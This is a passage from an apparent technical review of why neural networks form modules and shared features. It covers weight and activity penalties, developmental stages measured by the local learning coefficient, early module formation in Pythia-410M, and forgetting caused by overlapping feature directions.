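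Modularity may not require changing goals either. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules arise because the same set of genes must produce several patterns of activity under different conditions, and gain new patterns without destroying old ones. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selecting for a second pattern raised the average normalized modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and that the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

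Training a language model on mixed data is arguably closer to this second situation, because one set of weights has to handle many kinds of text. But having several tasks isn't enough by itself to make a network modular. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to remember two independent things, and the units responded to mixtures of both unless training penalized information shared between two groups of units.

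### Costs on connections

Penalising connections favours modularity because links between unrelated parts of a task add to the penalty and do little to improve performance. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune and colleagues (2013) evolved networks to decide whether certain patterns appeared in both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input. Networks selected for both good performance and a low connection penalty became more modular than those selected for performance alone. They also performed better after the same number of generations, apparently because the penalty made good solutions easier to find.

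Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) applied a similar idea to gradient descent in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave every unit a position in space, penalized each connection for its length as well as its strength, and sometimes swapped the positions of units to shorten the connections. On small tasks with independent parts, the trained networks split into modules visible in a drawing of the network.

Whether a penalty on weights encourages modularity depends on its form. The two most common penalties are L1, which adds up the weights' absolute values, and L2, which adds up their squares. Suppose two units each read a different one of two inputs, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, the weights become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each unit reads both inputs. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. The absolute values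 add up to 2 for the separate arrangement and 2.83 for the mixed one, so the L1 penalty is lower for the separate one. L1 also pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one, while the push from L2 weakens as the weight shrinks and rarely brings it all the way to zero.

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) compared these penalties in a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at separate outputs. The researchers silenced each weight in turn, measured the change at each output, and selected the weights with the largest effects on each calculation. Their modularity score is higher when each of these weights mostly affects a single calculation.

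Without a penalty, the median scores in the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A weak L1 penalty raised the scores in the second and third layers to 0.44 and 0.48. With a penalty five times as strong, the third layer reached 0.88, and doubling that penalty gave 0.87. The second layer had intermediate scores, and the first remained only weakly specialized. At the same nominal strength, L2 gave lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers. More weights were also selected for one calculation under L2, and they did worse at that calculation when the rest were silenced.

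Shi, Ouyang and Qian also recombined the extracted parts without retraining, feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to calculate a(a + b). With the two stronger L1 penalties, the recombined parts matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that calculation. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but with much larger sets of weights.

This is good evidence that an L1 penalty can produce functional modules, but the comparison with L2 is flawed. At the same nominal strength, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 penalty and only 0.01 to the L2 penalty, so L2 was effectively much weaker for small weights. The separate outputs may also account for some of the specialization in the last hidden layer. Still, rotation provably leaves an L2 penalty unchanged, and this matters for large models because weight decay, a standard part of their training, is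 essentially an L2 penalty.

### Costs on activity

Penalizing activity can separate variables even when L2 is the only penalty on the weights. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) studies networks that must reconstruct several variables perfectly with as little energy as possible. The energy is the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights. The networks' activations, like the firing rates of real neurons and the outputs of a ReLU, can't be negative.

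Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of zero and can be −1, 0 or 1. A unit that represents only s₁ needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activation, s₁ + 1, from going negative, and a unit for s₂ needs the same. A mixed unit has an activation of s₁ + s₂ plus its own baseline. The table shows s₁ + s₂ for each combination.

| | s₂ = −1 | s₂ = 0 | s₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ = −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
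| s₁ = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top left corner determines the mixed unit's baseline. If that combination never occurs, and the others occur at rates that keep the variables uncorrelated with an average of zero, the baseline can be lower:

| | Corner present | Corner missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| Baseline of the mixed unit | 2 | 1 |
| Energy of that baseline | 4 | 1 |
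| Energy of two separate baselines | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cheaper choice | Separate units | Some mixing |

The outcome depends on the baselines because the rest of the activity uses the same energy either way. A mixed unit alone can't distinguish the two variables, so the network still needs other units. The comparison shows whether the network saves energy by moving part of its code into a mixed unit.

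Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for any set of data. With two variables, the best representation is modular if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here "min" is the lowest value in the data and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product. Each variable is measured from its average and, if necessary, flipped so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest.

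Correlated variables can satisfy this condition. Suppose both variables are always 1 or −1, with opposite signs 90% of the time and the remaining 10% split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average product is −0.8, a strong negative correlation. With both weights equal to 1, the left side is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the right side is 2, so the condition still holds and the variables separate. In general, the variables separate if every corner of their joint range occurs in the data, however rarely. This is why the title contrasts range with independence.

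The researchers confirmed the condition by showing that removing a single data point turned the best representation from modular to mixed. They then tested more complicated networks that the proof doesn't cover. One had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in the region it was. Others reconstructed sets of variables or images. Removing corners from the variables' joint range made the representations much more mixed, while correlations that kept the corners had a smaller effect. In recurrent networks that produced two waves, the waves shared units if one frequency was a multiple of the other, because certain combinations of values then never occurred.

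As a control, the pixel network was also trained without the penalties and the ban on negative activations, and it didn't separate the variables even when they were independent. The shape of the data determines which variables should separate, but only when the network is already under pressure to save energy.

The theory also assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives extremely rare combinations more influence than they would have in practice. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed the network to give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare combinations. The original proof covers only variables that enter the network along perpendicular directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended it to overlapping inputs and found that the overlap can make the network mix variables it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

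### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can have a similar effect to an energy cost. Qian and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. During training they added random noise to every hidden unit, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activation. With α = 0, the variance was the same at every activation. With α = 1, it grew in proportion to the size of the activation, as it roughly does in some biological neurons, and with α = 2 it grew with the square.

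The weights formed four clear groups, one for each function, when α was 1 or 2 but not when it was 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the average error that the noise adds is

σ² Σ W²|h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, W is an outgoing weight, and the sum covers every connection from the hidden layer. When α = 0 the activation drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, which is indifferent to rotation. When α = 1, a unit with an activation of 2 adds twice as much error through the same weight as a unit with an activation of 1, and when α = 2 it adds four times as much. The network can then reduce its error by avoiding strong activity in units that feed many outputs.

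A linear network learning simpler functions didn't become modular even with α = 2, so activity-dependent noise seems to produce modules only if the units are non-linear. Qian and colleagues also replaced the noise with a fixed penalty that multiplies squared outgoing weights by activity. This produced modules too, without the slow training that noise causes.

Stronger noise made the network more modular but increased its error on new data. The method also required many training examples, and this requirement grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. It is therefore a poor way to discover modules from little data. However, a network that started out modular did learn and generalize better on tasks with the same structure. The task was also an ideal case, because its four parts had no features in common.

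### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Béna and Goodman's experiments with two connected groups of units, described earlier, showed that sparse connections between the groups rarely produce specialization on their own. In later work, they varied the inputs, the number of units and the number of connections to see what else affects specialization.

The groups of units specialized more when they were small and had few connections between them. When both groups received both digits, size mattered most, and specialization appeared at about the point where neither group had enough units to recognize both digits by itself. When each group received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most, because a group could get information about the other digit only through them. Giving one group digits and the other letters also increased specialization, probably because skill at recognizing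 one helps less with the other.

A shortage of units here favours dividing the work between groups, whereas in the toy models of superposition it made features share units. These results are compatible because a group that can't hold both recognition procedures may handle only one, with the other group handling the second, and features within each group can still overlap. To predict the arrangement from a shortage of units, we therefore also need to know what the units have to do and whether another group can take over part of the work.

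Béna and Goodman also found that strong correlation between the digits prevented specialization. This may not contradict the theory that range matters more than correlation, because their networks didn't have the same energy penalties and some of the apparent mixing could come from their main measure. That measure scores how well each group's activity predicts each digit. If the digits are correlated, a group that represents only its own digit also predicts the other fairly well. Dorrell and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the information a unit carries about one variable when the others are already known.

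The number of input dimensions may also matter. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi studied networks trained on context-dependent tasks, where the right response to the same input depends on the situation. They report that, with no restriction on the wiring, specialized groups of units emerged only when the input was low-dimensional. The modular networks learned related tasks quickly, but the non-modular ones were quicker at unrelated tasks. The finding about input dimensions is hard to apply to language models, because the input to each layer has thousands of dimensions but a particular task may depend on only a few variables.

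### Building modules in during training

Engineers can impose modularity directly, for example by penalizing connections between preselected groups of units. This reliably produces structural modules, but Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that earlier work found the groups didn't reliably become more specialized in function.

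Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer into groups that competed for each image. They kept only the group with the strongest activity and set the others to zero. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a clear winner for each image. A second term rewarded equal use of the groups across many images, because a group that wins more often also gets more training and could otherwise end up winning every time. Neither term used the image labels, although the main classification loss did.

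A small image network with four groups in one layer reached 57.8% accuracy on a 100-class dataset, compared with 58.8% for normal training. The mutual information between the winning group and the image's class rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four groups. Related classes, such as dog breeds, ended up in the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

The effect of competition on accuracy depended on the layer. In single runs, competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points according to the paper's results table (the text gives 3.0), while competition in the later layers raised it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that the early features are too general to divide without losing useful shared computation. With 16 groups in the middle layer, accuracy was 56.8%.

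The ablation results are weaker than the information scores suggest. When the researchers silenced a group in the middle layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and 11.4 points on the others. That difference of 11.0 points was barely larger than the 10.6 points in an ordinary network divided into the same number of groups. The effect was clearer in the last hidden layer, where the difference was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without it. With competition, the winning group became a much better guide to the class, but in the middle layer, silencing a group was hardly more selective in its effects than silencing an arbitrary group of units.

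Weight-sparse transformers take the penalty on connections to an extreme. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. This part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of a normal model with a similar loss. However, a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a normal model of the same ability. A small circuit also isn't necessarily a module, because circuits for different tasks can share units.

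Gradient routing lets researchers choose what each part of a network learns. Cloud and colleagues (2024) assigned different kinds of training data to different regions of a network. When the network trained on one kind of data, they used a mask to block or reduce weight updates outside the assigned region. In one experiment, half of a narrow layer learned to represent the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and the other half learned 5 to 9. In language models, they could train an unwanted ability into one region and then delete that region. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, which makes it difficult to remove one ability without lowering performance on the rest.

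These methods show that training can produce useful modules, but they don't explain modules in normally trained models. Competition and gradient routing impose a division into groups, which normal training doesn't do, and weight-sparse training adds a constraint that isn't used to train most large models.

### Why do domains stay apart if exclusive features are cheap to pack?

Han and colleagues found that tasks from different domains relied on largely different units. The toy models of superposition might lead us to expect more sharing, because they showed that two features that never occur together can share units with almost no crosstalk. Features used for arithmetic seldom need to be active at the same time as features used for social reasoning.

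The pressure to save energy doesn't explain this. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, are represented by either one shared unit or two dedicated ones. If only one feature is active, the total squared activity is 1 in both arrangements. If both are active, it is 2² = 4 for the shared unit and 1 + 1 = 2 for the dedicated units. Saving energy is therefore a reason to separate features that occur together, but it makes no difference to features that never do. If anything, under both the packing and energy pressures, a network should separate features within a domain before it separates the domains.

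Part of the answer may be that Han and colleagues' measurements would miss most superposition, because they mainly compared short lists of the most important units for each task. A unit on the multiplication list might also carry features for cookery, law and poetry without appearing on any other task's list in the study. Two short lists can therefore have little overlap even when there is a great deal of superposition.

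Domains overlapped more in Han and colleagues' longer lists, and strongly selective units were rare in Armstrong and colleagues' study. Both findings suggest that, outside a specialized minority, units are widely shared between domains. But neither study identified the feature directions in the shared units, so we don't know whether the sharing comes from separate features packed into the same units or from features that several domains use.

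Reuse could also explain why tasks within a domain have similar lists of important units, and it is probably the simplest explanation. Addition and subtraction both need features for numbers, so the same units will matter for both, even without any pressure to separate arithmetic from grammar. Reuse isn't guaranteed, though, because Csordás and colleagues' networks sometimes learned the same operation twice. To test this explanation in a language model, researchers would need to check whether the tasks use the same directions in their shared units.

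Packing arguments may also apply better to storage than to computation. A unit that detects French recipes has to read both the French feature and the recipe feature, so features that occur together may need to share a unit even though their crosstalk is greater. Domains could then form around features that the network often combines. They need not, because constructions for computing in superposition show that networks can also combine features using randomly shared units. Nobody has tested this idea for whole domains in a large language model.

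The penalties that produce modules in small networks are weaker candidates. Weight decay is common in language-model training, but Qian and colleagues found that noise equivalent to an L2 penalty didn't produce modules, and Shi, Ouyang and Qian found less specialization with L2 than with L1. Most language models are trained without an explicit penalty on activity. Interference during learning might also favor modules, since examples from different domains can push shared weights in conflicting directions, and units used by only one domain would avoid the conflict. This resembles the effect of changing goals, but it is untested as an explanation for the domains in large language models.

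Training matching models on two domains could separate some of these explanations, if the models differed only in how often the domains appear in the same text and the total amount of each domain stayed constant. If exclusivity encourages packing, models that never see the domains together should have more units carrying features from both. If reuse explains the pattern, adding features that both domains need should increase the overlap between the domains' lists, and the shared units should carry the same directions for both.

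## When during training do shared features and modules appear?

In toy networks, superposition develops in sudden steps, and the loss drops each time the feature directions rearrange. In language models, groups of units with related functions seem to settle early, while individual units keep changing roles much longer. But few studies have followed modules through training, and the most detailed one concentrates on about the first hundred steps of a small model.

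### Jumps in the toy model

"Toy Models of Superposition" mostly examines finished networks, but it also follows a few during training. In one network, which ended up storing all its features in opposite pairs, the paper tracks how much capacity each feature received. Some features jumped from one capacity to another and swapped places, and the loss fell suddenly at the same moments. The paper suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger networks may consist of many small jumps like these.

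Another network had three units for six features, which came in two sets of three, with the features in each set occurring together. It first learned a linear solution and later moved to a better one that used the ReLU. The change again showed up as a separate phase in the loss curve.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a smaller case with two units and six features, only one of which is active at a time. They proved that several arrangements of the features as regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The steps of gradient descent shrink with the gradient, so the loss curve flattens near such a point. The loss drops when the network moves to a better arrangement. For example, a network may spend a long time at a pentagon, with five features stored and the sixth dropped.

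### Measuring how degenerate a solution is

Chen and colleagues related these jumps to degeneracy. A solution is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave the loss the same. They measured degeneracy with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small margin ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The table shows three possible losses for a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂.

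| Loss | λ | Volume left when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/100 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

In the second row, w₂ has no effect on the loss, so the region shrinks in only one direction. In the third row, the loss is also very flat around the best value of w₁. A lower coefficient therefore means a more degenerate solution, and a simpler one in the sense that the data determine fewer of the weights precisely.

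Counting constraints gives the coefficient λ for some polygons, because each constraint adds 1/2. The network has 12 weights and six biases. In a hexagon, the loss determines all 18 parameters except for the rotation of the whole figure, which leaves 17 constraints, so λ is 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights can vary within limits and its bias can take any negative value, because the ReLU keeps its output at zero. That removes three constraints, so λ is 7.

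| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output always 0 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, sixth output always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In the middle row, the network has dropped the sixth feature and outputs that feature's average, 1/12. Chen and colleagues saw training move from the first pentagon to the second. More generally, the estimated coefficient rose when the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

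The theory behind the coefficient concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weight settings by how well they fit the data. With n training examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss. When n is small, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss matters more. The theory predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled weight settings, this happened between 600 and 700.

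Gradient descent doesn't have to follow the same path, and the experiments never showed it moving from a pentagon to a hexagon. The runs also started near a four-sided arrangement, or from samples of the Bayesian solution for a small dataset, which made the jumps easier to observe. The results are good evidence that the polygons explain the plateaus in these runs, but they don't show how often a network with an ordinary random start would go through the same sequence.

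Unfinished training can also look like superposition, because features that overlap at one checkpoint may separate later. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), features in some toy networks appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, although the networks had enough dimensions for every feature. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was almost zero. Very sparse features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn them.

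### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the same coefficient to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. At each checkpoint, they made small random changes to the weights, with a pull towards low loss and back towards the starting point, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates a degenerate solution. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network usually hasn't reached in the middle of training. The estimates were stable in practice, but their meaning at that point is less certain.

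Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off. They then checked whether anything else had changed in each stage. For a language model with about 3 million parameters, they found the following:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use the positions of tokens |
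| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads learn to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | No major change found |

Attention heads are the separate parts of an attention layer. The heads that form in the third and fourth stages of training work together. If a name such as "Ada Lovelace" has appeared earlier in the text, they help the model predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada".

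The match between stages and abilities is informative because Hoogland and colleagues used only the coefficient to set the stage boundaries. Repeated training runs also went through similar stages. But they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between degeneracy and the new abilities. The model also had only attention layers, without the feedforward units in which researchers usually look for modules. The stages therefore show when certain abilities appeared, but not whether those abilities' features shared units.

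But the coefficient fell in the language model's third stage, and it fell strikingly in two late stages of the other transformer, which had learned to infer a linear rule from examples. During those two stages, many of the weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, so the model's prediction came from only a few dimensions. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. One would not have predicted these simplifications from the toy model's staircase pattern, and Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development don't account for them.

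Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the coefficient for separate parts of a network and for different kinds of data. These measurements can show which part of a network is changing, but researchers still have to find out what the change does.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead followed individual features across checkpoints, using the output-layer weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final weights reconstructed early checkpoints poorly. Separate autoencoders for each of 32 checkpoints could reconstruct the weights, but they used far more active latents and gave no way to match latents between checkpoints. A single dictionary trained on many checkpoints solved both problems but needed extra parameters for every checkpoint. A finished model's feature directions therefore describe its early training poorly, either because the directions move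 or because some of the features don't exist yet.

### Groups settle before individual units

Zhang and colleagues, who found specialized groups of units in fully trained transformers, also trained two models from scratch to see when the groups formed. One was a Switch Transformer, which has some layers divided into 16 groups called experts and sends each token to one expert per layer. The other was T5, an ordinary transformer, whose units they divided into 16 groups after training.

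One study scored how well each unit's activity predicted the answer in hundreds of small tests, such as which sense of a word a sentence uses or whether a stated fact is true. For each test, it ranked individual units and groups of units by score, then compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. A correlation of 1 would mean the order hadn't changed. The ranking of groups reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual units didn't reach it until about 75%.

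A group's score is an average over many units, so it should fluctuate less than a single unit's score. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this with random groups, which also settled later than the real ones. T5's groups may still seem stable partly because the researchers chose them using the final checkpoint. The Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem because its groups were fixed before training, but its proportion of specialized experts took longer to settle. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints could also miss a slow drift that adds up.

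### Does activity separate before wiring?

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, asked whether functional or structural modules come first. They trained the recurrent networks mentioned earlier to remember two independent bits, while penalizing information shared between two preselected halves of each network. They tracked functional modularity by measuring whether units in the same half had correlated activity, and structural modularity by measuring whether connections were stronger within each half than between the halves.

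All 20 networks learned the task, but only 10 developed clear structural modules. In those 10, functional modularity rose quickly in the first 300 training steps, while structural modularity increased more gradually. In the unsuccessful run that Tomoda and colleagues describe in detail, one half handled both bits and the other produced mostly noise, so the shared information stayed low even though the halves had not divided the task.

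The same order appeared in networks trained to separate two mixed signals. An L2 penalty on the weights had little effect on functional modularity (0.375 with the penalty and 0.380 without), but structural modularity was 0.088 with the penalty and 0.013 without. An L2 penalty doesn't favour separate arrangements by itself, but once another pressure has separated the activity, it can shrink connections that the network no longer needs.

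This order may not apply to other networks. The penalty on shared information acts directly on activity, so it isn't surprising that activity separated first. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a structural change came first. The attention heads that would later continue repeated sequences began to read from and write to the same part of the model's activations before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed.

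### The first hundred steps of Pythia-410M

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, looked for modules much earlier in training. They trained Pythia-410M, which has 98,304 feedforward units, and scored the units at every step with attribution patching, the method Han and colleagues had applied to finished models. They used 14 tasks involving language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they listed the top-scoring 1% of units (983), and they measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of units on one task's list that were also on the other's.

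Most of the results come from three tasks about matching a noun to the word before it, as in "this book" and "these books". One task uses regular nouns, another uses irregular nouns such as "mice", and the third puts an adjective before the noun, as in "these old books". Before training, the lists for regular and irregular nouns had an overlap of 0.153, or about 150 shared units. This was 3.6 times the baseline of 0.042 and about 15 times what two random lists would share.

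The overlap stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 for the first 17 steps of one run. It then rose by 0.067 between steps 18 and 19, and by 0.154 between steps 79 and 80. After that, it stayed between 0.53 and 0.61. The other run had similar rises at steps 23–25 and 74–75. Each step used about 2 million tokens, so the second rise came after roughly 150 to 170 million tokens. Li and Li don't know what triggered it. The learning rate was increasing throughout, but the size of the changes in overlap was only weakly related to it.

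The rest of the model's organization had not yet appeared. The physical-reasoning tasks overlapped with one another about as much as they did with tasks from other domains, except that two of them briefly overlapped more around steps 19 to 23. The model had barely begun to learn these tasks, and Li and Li take this as a sign that modules form only in domains that a model is learning. Their interpretation fits Han and colleagues' finding that GPT-2, which did badly at reasoning tasks, had no clear reasoning modules. However, Li and Li's evidence comes from very few tasks.

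The study has other serious limits. It is a preprint with two training runs of a single model, and the runs used different numerical precision. Li and Li also alternated between two measurement slots on odd and even steps, which produced an artificial two-step pattern in the data. This could have exaggerated some single-step jumps, although it wouldn't explain why the overlap stayed high afterwards. A later drop of 0.151, followed almost immediately by a rise of 0.149, was nearly as large as the biggest jump and remains unexplained.

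The baseline is also questionable. It is the average overlap, after one training step, between the adjective task and the other two agreement tasks. All three tasks test almost the same grammar rule, yet only one of the three pairs had a high overlap at the start. The initial overlaps therefore don't seem to closely reflect the abilities the model later develops.

### Structure in an untrained network

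An untrained network has no abilities that ablation could damage, so it can't have functional modules in the usual sense. The overlap at step 0 must have another source, and the scoring method is a likely one.

Attribution patching uses only activation differences and gradients, which even a network with random weights has. If two tasks both replace "this" with "these", a unit that responds differently to those words can get a high score on both tasks, even if the network has learned nothing about nouns. This would explain why around 40% of the units on the lists for regular and irregular nouns were in the first layer, which is closest to the input words.

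In the adjective task, by contrast, every first-layer unit scored exactly zero. Attribution patching scores units at the last word of the prompt, which in this task is the adjective and doesn't change. In Pythia, the first layer's feedforward units receive no information from earlier words, so their activations wouldn't change either. But when Li and Li put a random word between the determiner (such as "this") and the noun, the number of first-layer units on the list fell only from 428 to about 410. This explanation doesn't account for that result, and they treat the cause as an open problem.

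The initial overlap was also nearly the same for different random starting weights, so it probably results from the tasks, the model's general design and the scoring method together, rather than from the details of one untrained network. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. They scored units on sets of varied sentences instead of pairs of nearly identical prompts, and in their untrained models even tests of the same function shared only about 1% of their top units, the share expected by chance.

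### Interference or an amplified accident?

Li and Li relate their findings to two explanations of modularity. The first is the interference explanation mentioned earlier, in which tasks move onto separate units because they conflict on shared ones. In the second, some units happen to suit a task slightly better at the start, and training amplifies this advantage until those units dominate the task, whether or not separation helps the network.

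Li and Li argue that interference can't be the origin of the modules because the overlap was there before learning began. This argument is weak if the initial overlap comes mainly from the prompts. Their main result, that sharing increased between two very similar tasks, could simply reflect reuse. Testing the interference explanation would require checking whether conflicting tasks come to share less. Li and Li did measure conflict between the two tasks' gradients within the shared units. In one run, the gradients conflicted more than in a random control while the shared group was growing, and aligned again after some units had left it. In the other run, the conflict was much weaker and never clearly different from the control.

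The evidence that training amplifies chance early differences between units is also mixed. In one run, 79% of the units on the final lists had a positive score at step 1, but in the other only 53–64% did, depending on the task. About half would by chance if positive and negative scores were equally common. By a stricter measure, between 9.5% and 21.8% of the units on a task's list at step 85 were already on it at step 1, against about 1% expected by chance. The start clearly had some influence, but most of the units joined the lists later. The units shared by the regular and irregular tasks also had more than twice the total gradient of those on the adjective task's list, but their weights didn't change faster. This doesn't fit a simple account in which favoured units grow faster.

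Both explanations could be partly right. The random starting weights may determine which units a task uses, while interference determines how far tasks separate. An experiment would have to measure these two outcomes separately. Researchers could train several networks from the same starting weights but present the data in different orders. If modules grow from chance differences in the starting weights, they should form in largely the same units each time, and giving the highest-scoring units new random weights before training should make the modules form elsewhere. To test interference, researchers could keep the starting weights fixed and vary only how much the tasks conflict. If interference drives separation, tasks that conflict more should separate more.

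Both experiments would need tasks whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Li and Li have designed a set of 22 tasks that separately vary the sentence template, the type of answer and the distance between related words, but they haven't run it yet.

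## Why does new learning damage what shared units already hold?

New learning can damage old abilities because training changes weights that the network also uses for old inputs. How much an old output changes depends on how much the activity patterns for the old and new inputs overlap. Superposition or shared features can cause this overlap. Whether the change does harm depends on what the new task requires.

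### One linear unit

A single unit with weights w has output w·a for an input a. Suppose its output for another input, b, is too high by an amount e. One step of gradient descent with step size η subtracts ηeb from the weights. This lowers the output for b by ηe(b·b), but it also lowers the output for a by ηe(a·b), even though the step was computed without using a. If both inputs have length 1, the output for a changes by a·b times as much as the output for b, so it changes half as much when a·b is 0.5 and not at all when the inputs are perpendicular.

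In the earlier example of a readout for French texts, lowering the output for recipes from 0.71 to 0 therefore also lowered the output for French texts by 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The size of this side effect depends on the overlap, but whether it helps or harms depends on the target outputs. If 0.71 had been the correct output for recipes, there would have been no error and the weights would not have changed. If the output for French texts had also been too high, the same training would have improved it.

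*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) applies the same rule to the last layer of a network. In its "frozen feature model", the earlier layers stay fixed after the first task, and later training changes only the final weights. Each new example then changes the output for an old input in proportion to the dot product of their activation patterns. Overlap is necessary for forgetting in this model but not sufficient, because if the second task uses exactly the same data as the first, the overlap is complete but the network is only being trained further on the first task.

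They focused on the last layer because the layers nearest the output changed most when image classifiers learned a second task. The classifiers were trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then on the other five. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their values from before the second task also restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the layers nearest the input.

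### Lost capacity and misread features

In most training, the earlier layers change too, so the feature directions move. Masip and colleagues break each movement into a rotation and a change of length, and distinguish two kinds of damage that can result.

The first is a loss of allocated capacity, which measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction. A feature loses capacity if it rotates towards another, or if it shrinks while overlapping with others (fading). Two features of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. The first feature's capacity also falls to 0.5 if its length stays at 1 and the other's doubles. A feature at right angles to all the others can shrink without losing capacity, unless its length reaches zero.

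The second kind of damage is readout misalignment, in which later layers still use weights fitted to the feature's old direction or length. If a feature perpendicular to the others shrinks to half its length, the old readout returns half the correct value, and doubling the readout weights corrects the error.

Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers can't undo a loss of capacity is too strong when a layer has enough dimensions for its features. For example, if a plane holds only two overlapping features, a linear readout can still recover each one exactly by using weights perpendicular to the other. Once the features outnumber the dimensions, a linear readout generally can't do this, and refitting the readout will reduce the crosstalk but not remove it.

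### How a feature moves during a new task

To work out when features move, Masip and colleagues analysed a small linear model that encodes known features along directions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and reads the layer with weights w. They trained it on task A and then on task B, with a new readout for B. During task B, the average change in the direction of feature i is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼsᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

| Symbol | Meaning |
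|---|---|
| η | Step size |
| w | Readout weights for task B |
| γⱼ = w·φⱼ | How strongly that readout relies on feature j |
| sᵢⱼ | Average product of the activations of features i and j in task B |
| βᵢ | Average product of feature i's activation and the correct output in task B |

The expression in brackets is the average product of the model's error and the activation of feature i. A feature therefore moves only if it is active when the model makes errors, and it always moves along w, in either direction. The readout also moves, along a weighted sum of the active features.

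An example with one feature and two units shows how this affects the old task. In task A, the correct output equals the feature's activation, and the feature's direction and the old readout are both (1, 0). The new readout is (0.6, 0.8), and for simplicity it stays fixed while the feature moves until task B has no error.

| Correct output in task B | New direction | Length | Value on the old readout |
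|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent from task B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Same as in task A | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Always 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Opposite of task A | (0.04, −1.28) | 1.28 | 0.04 |

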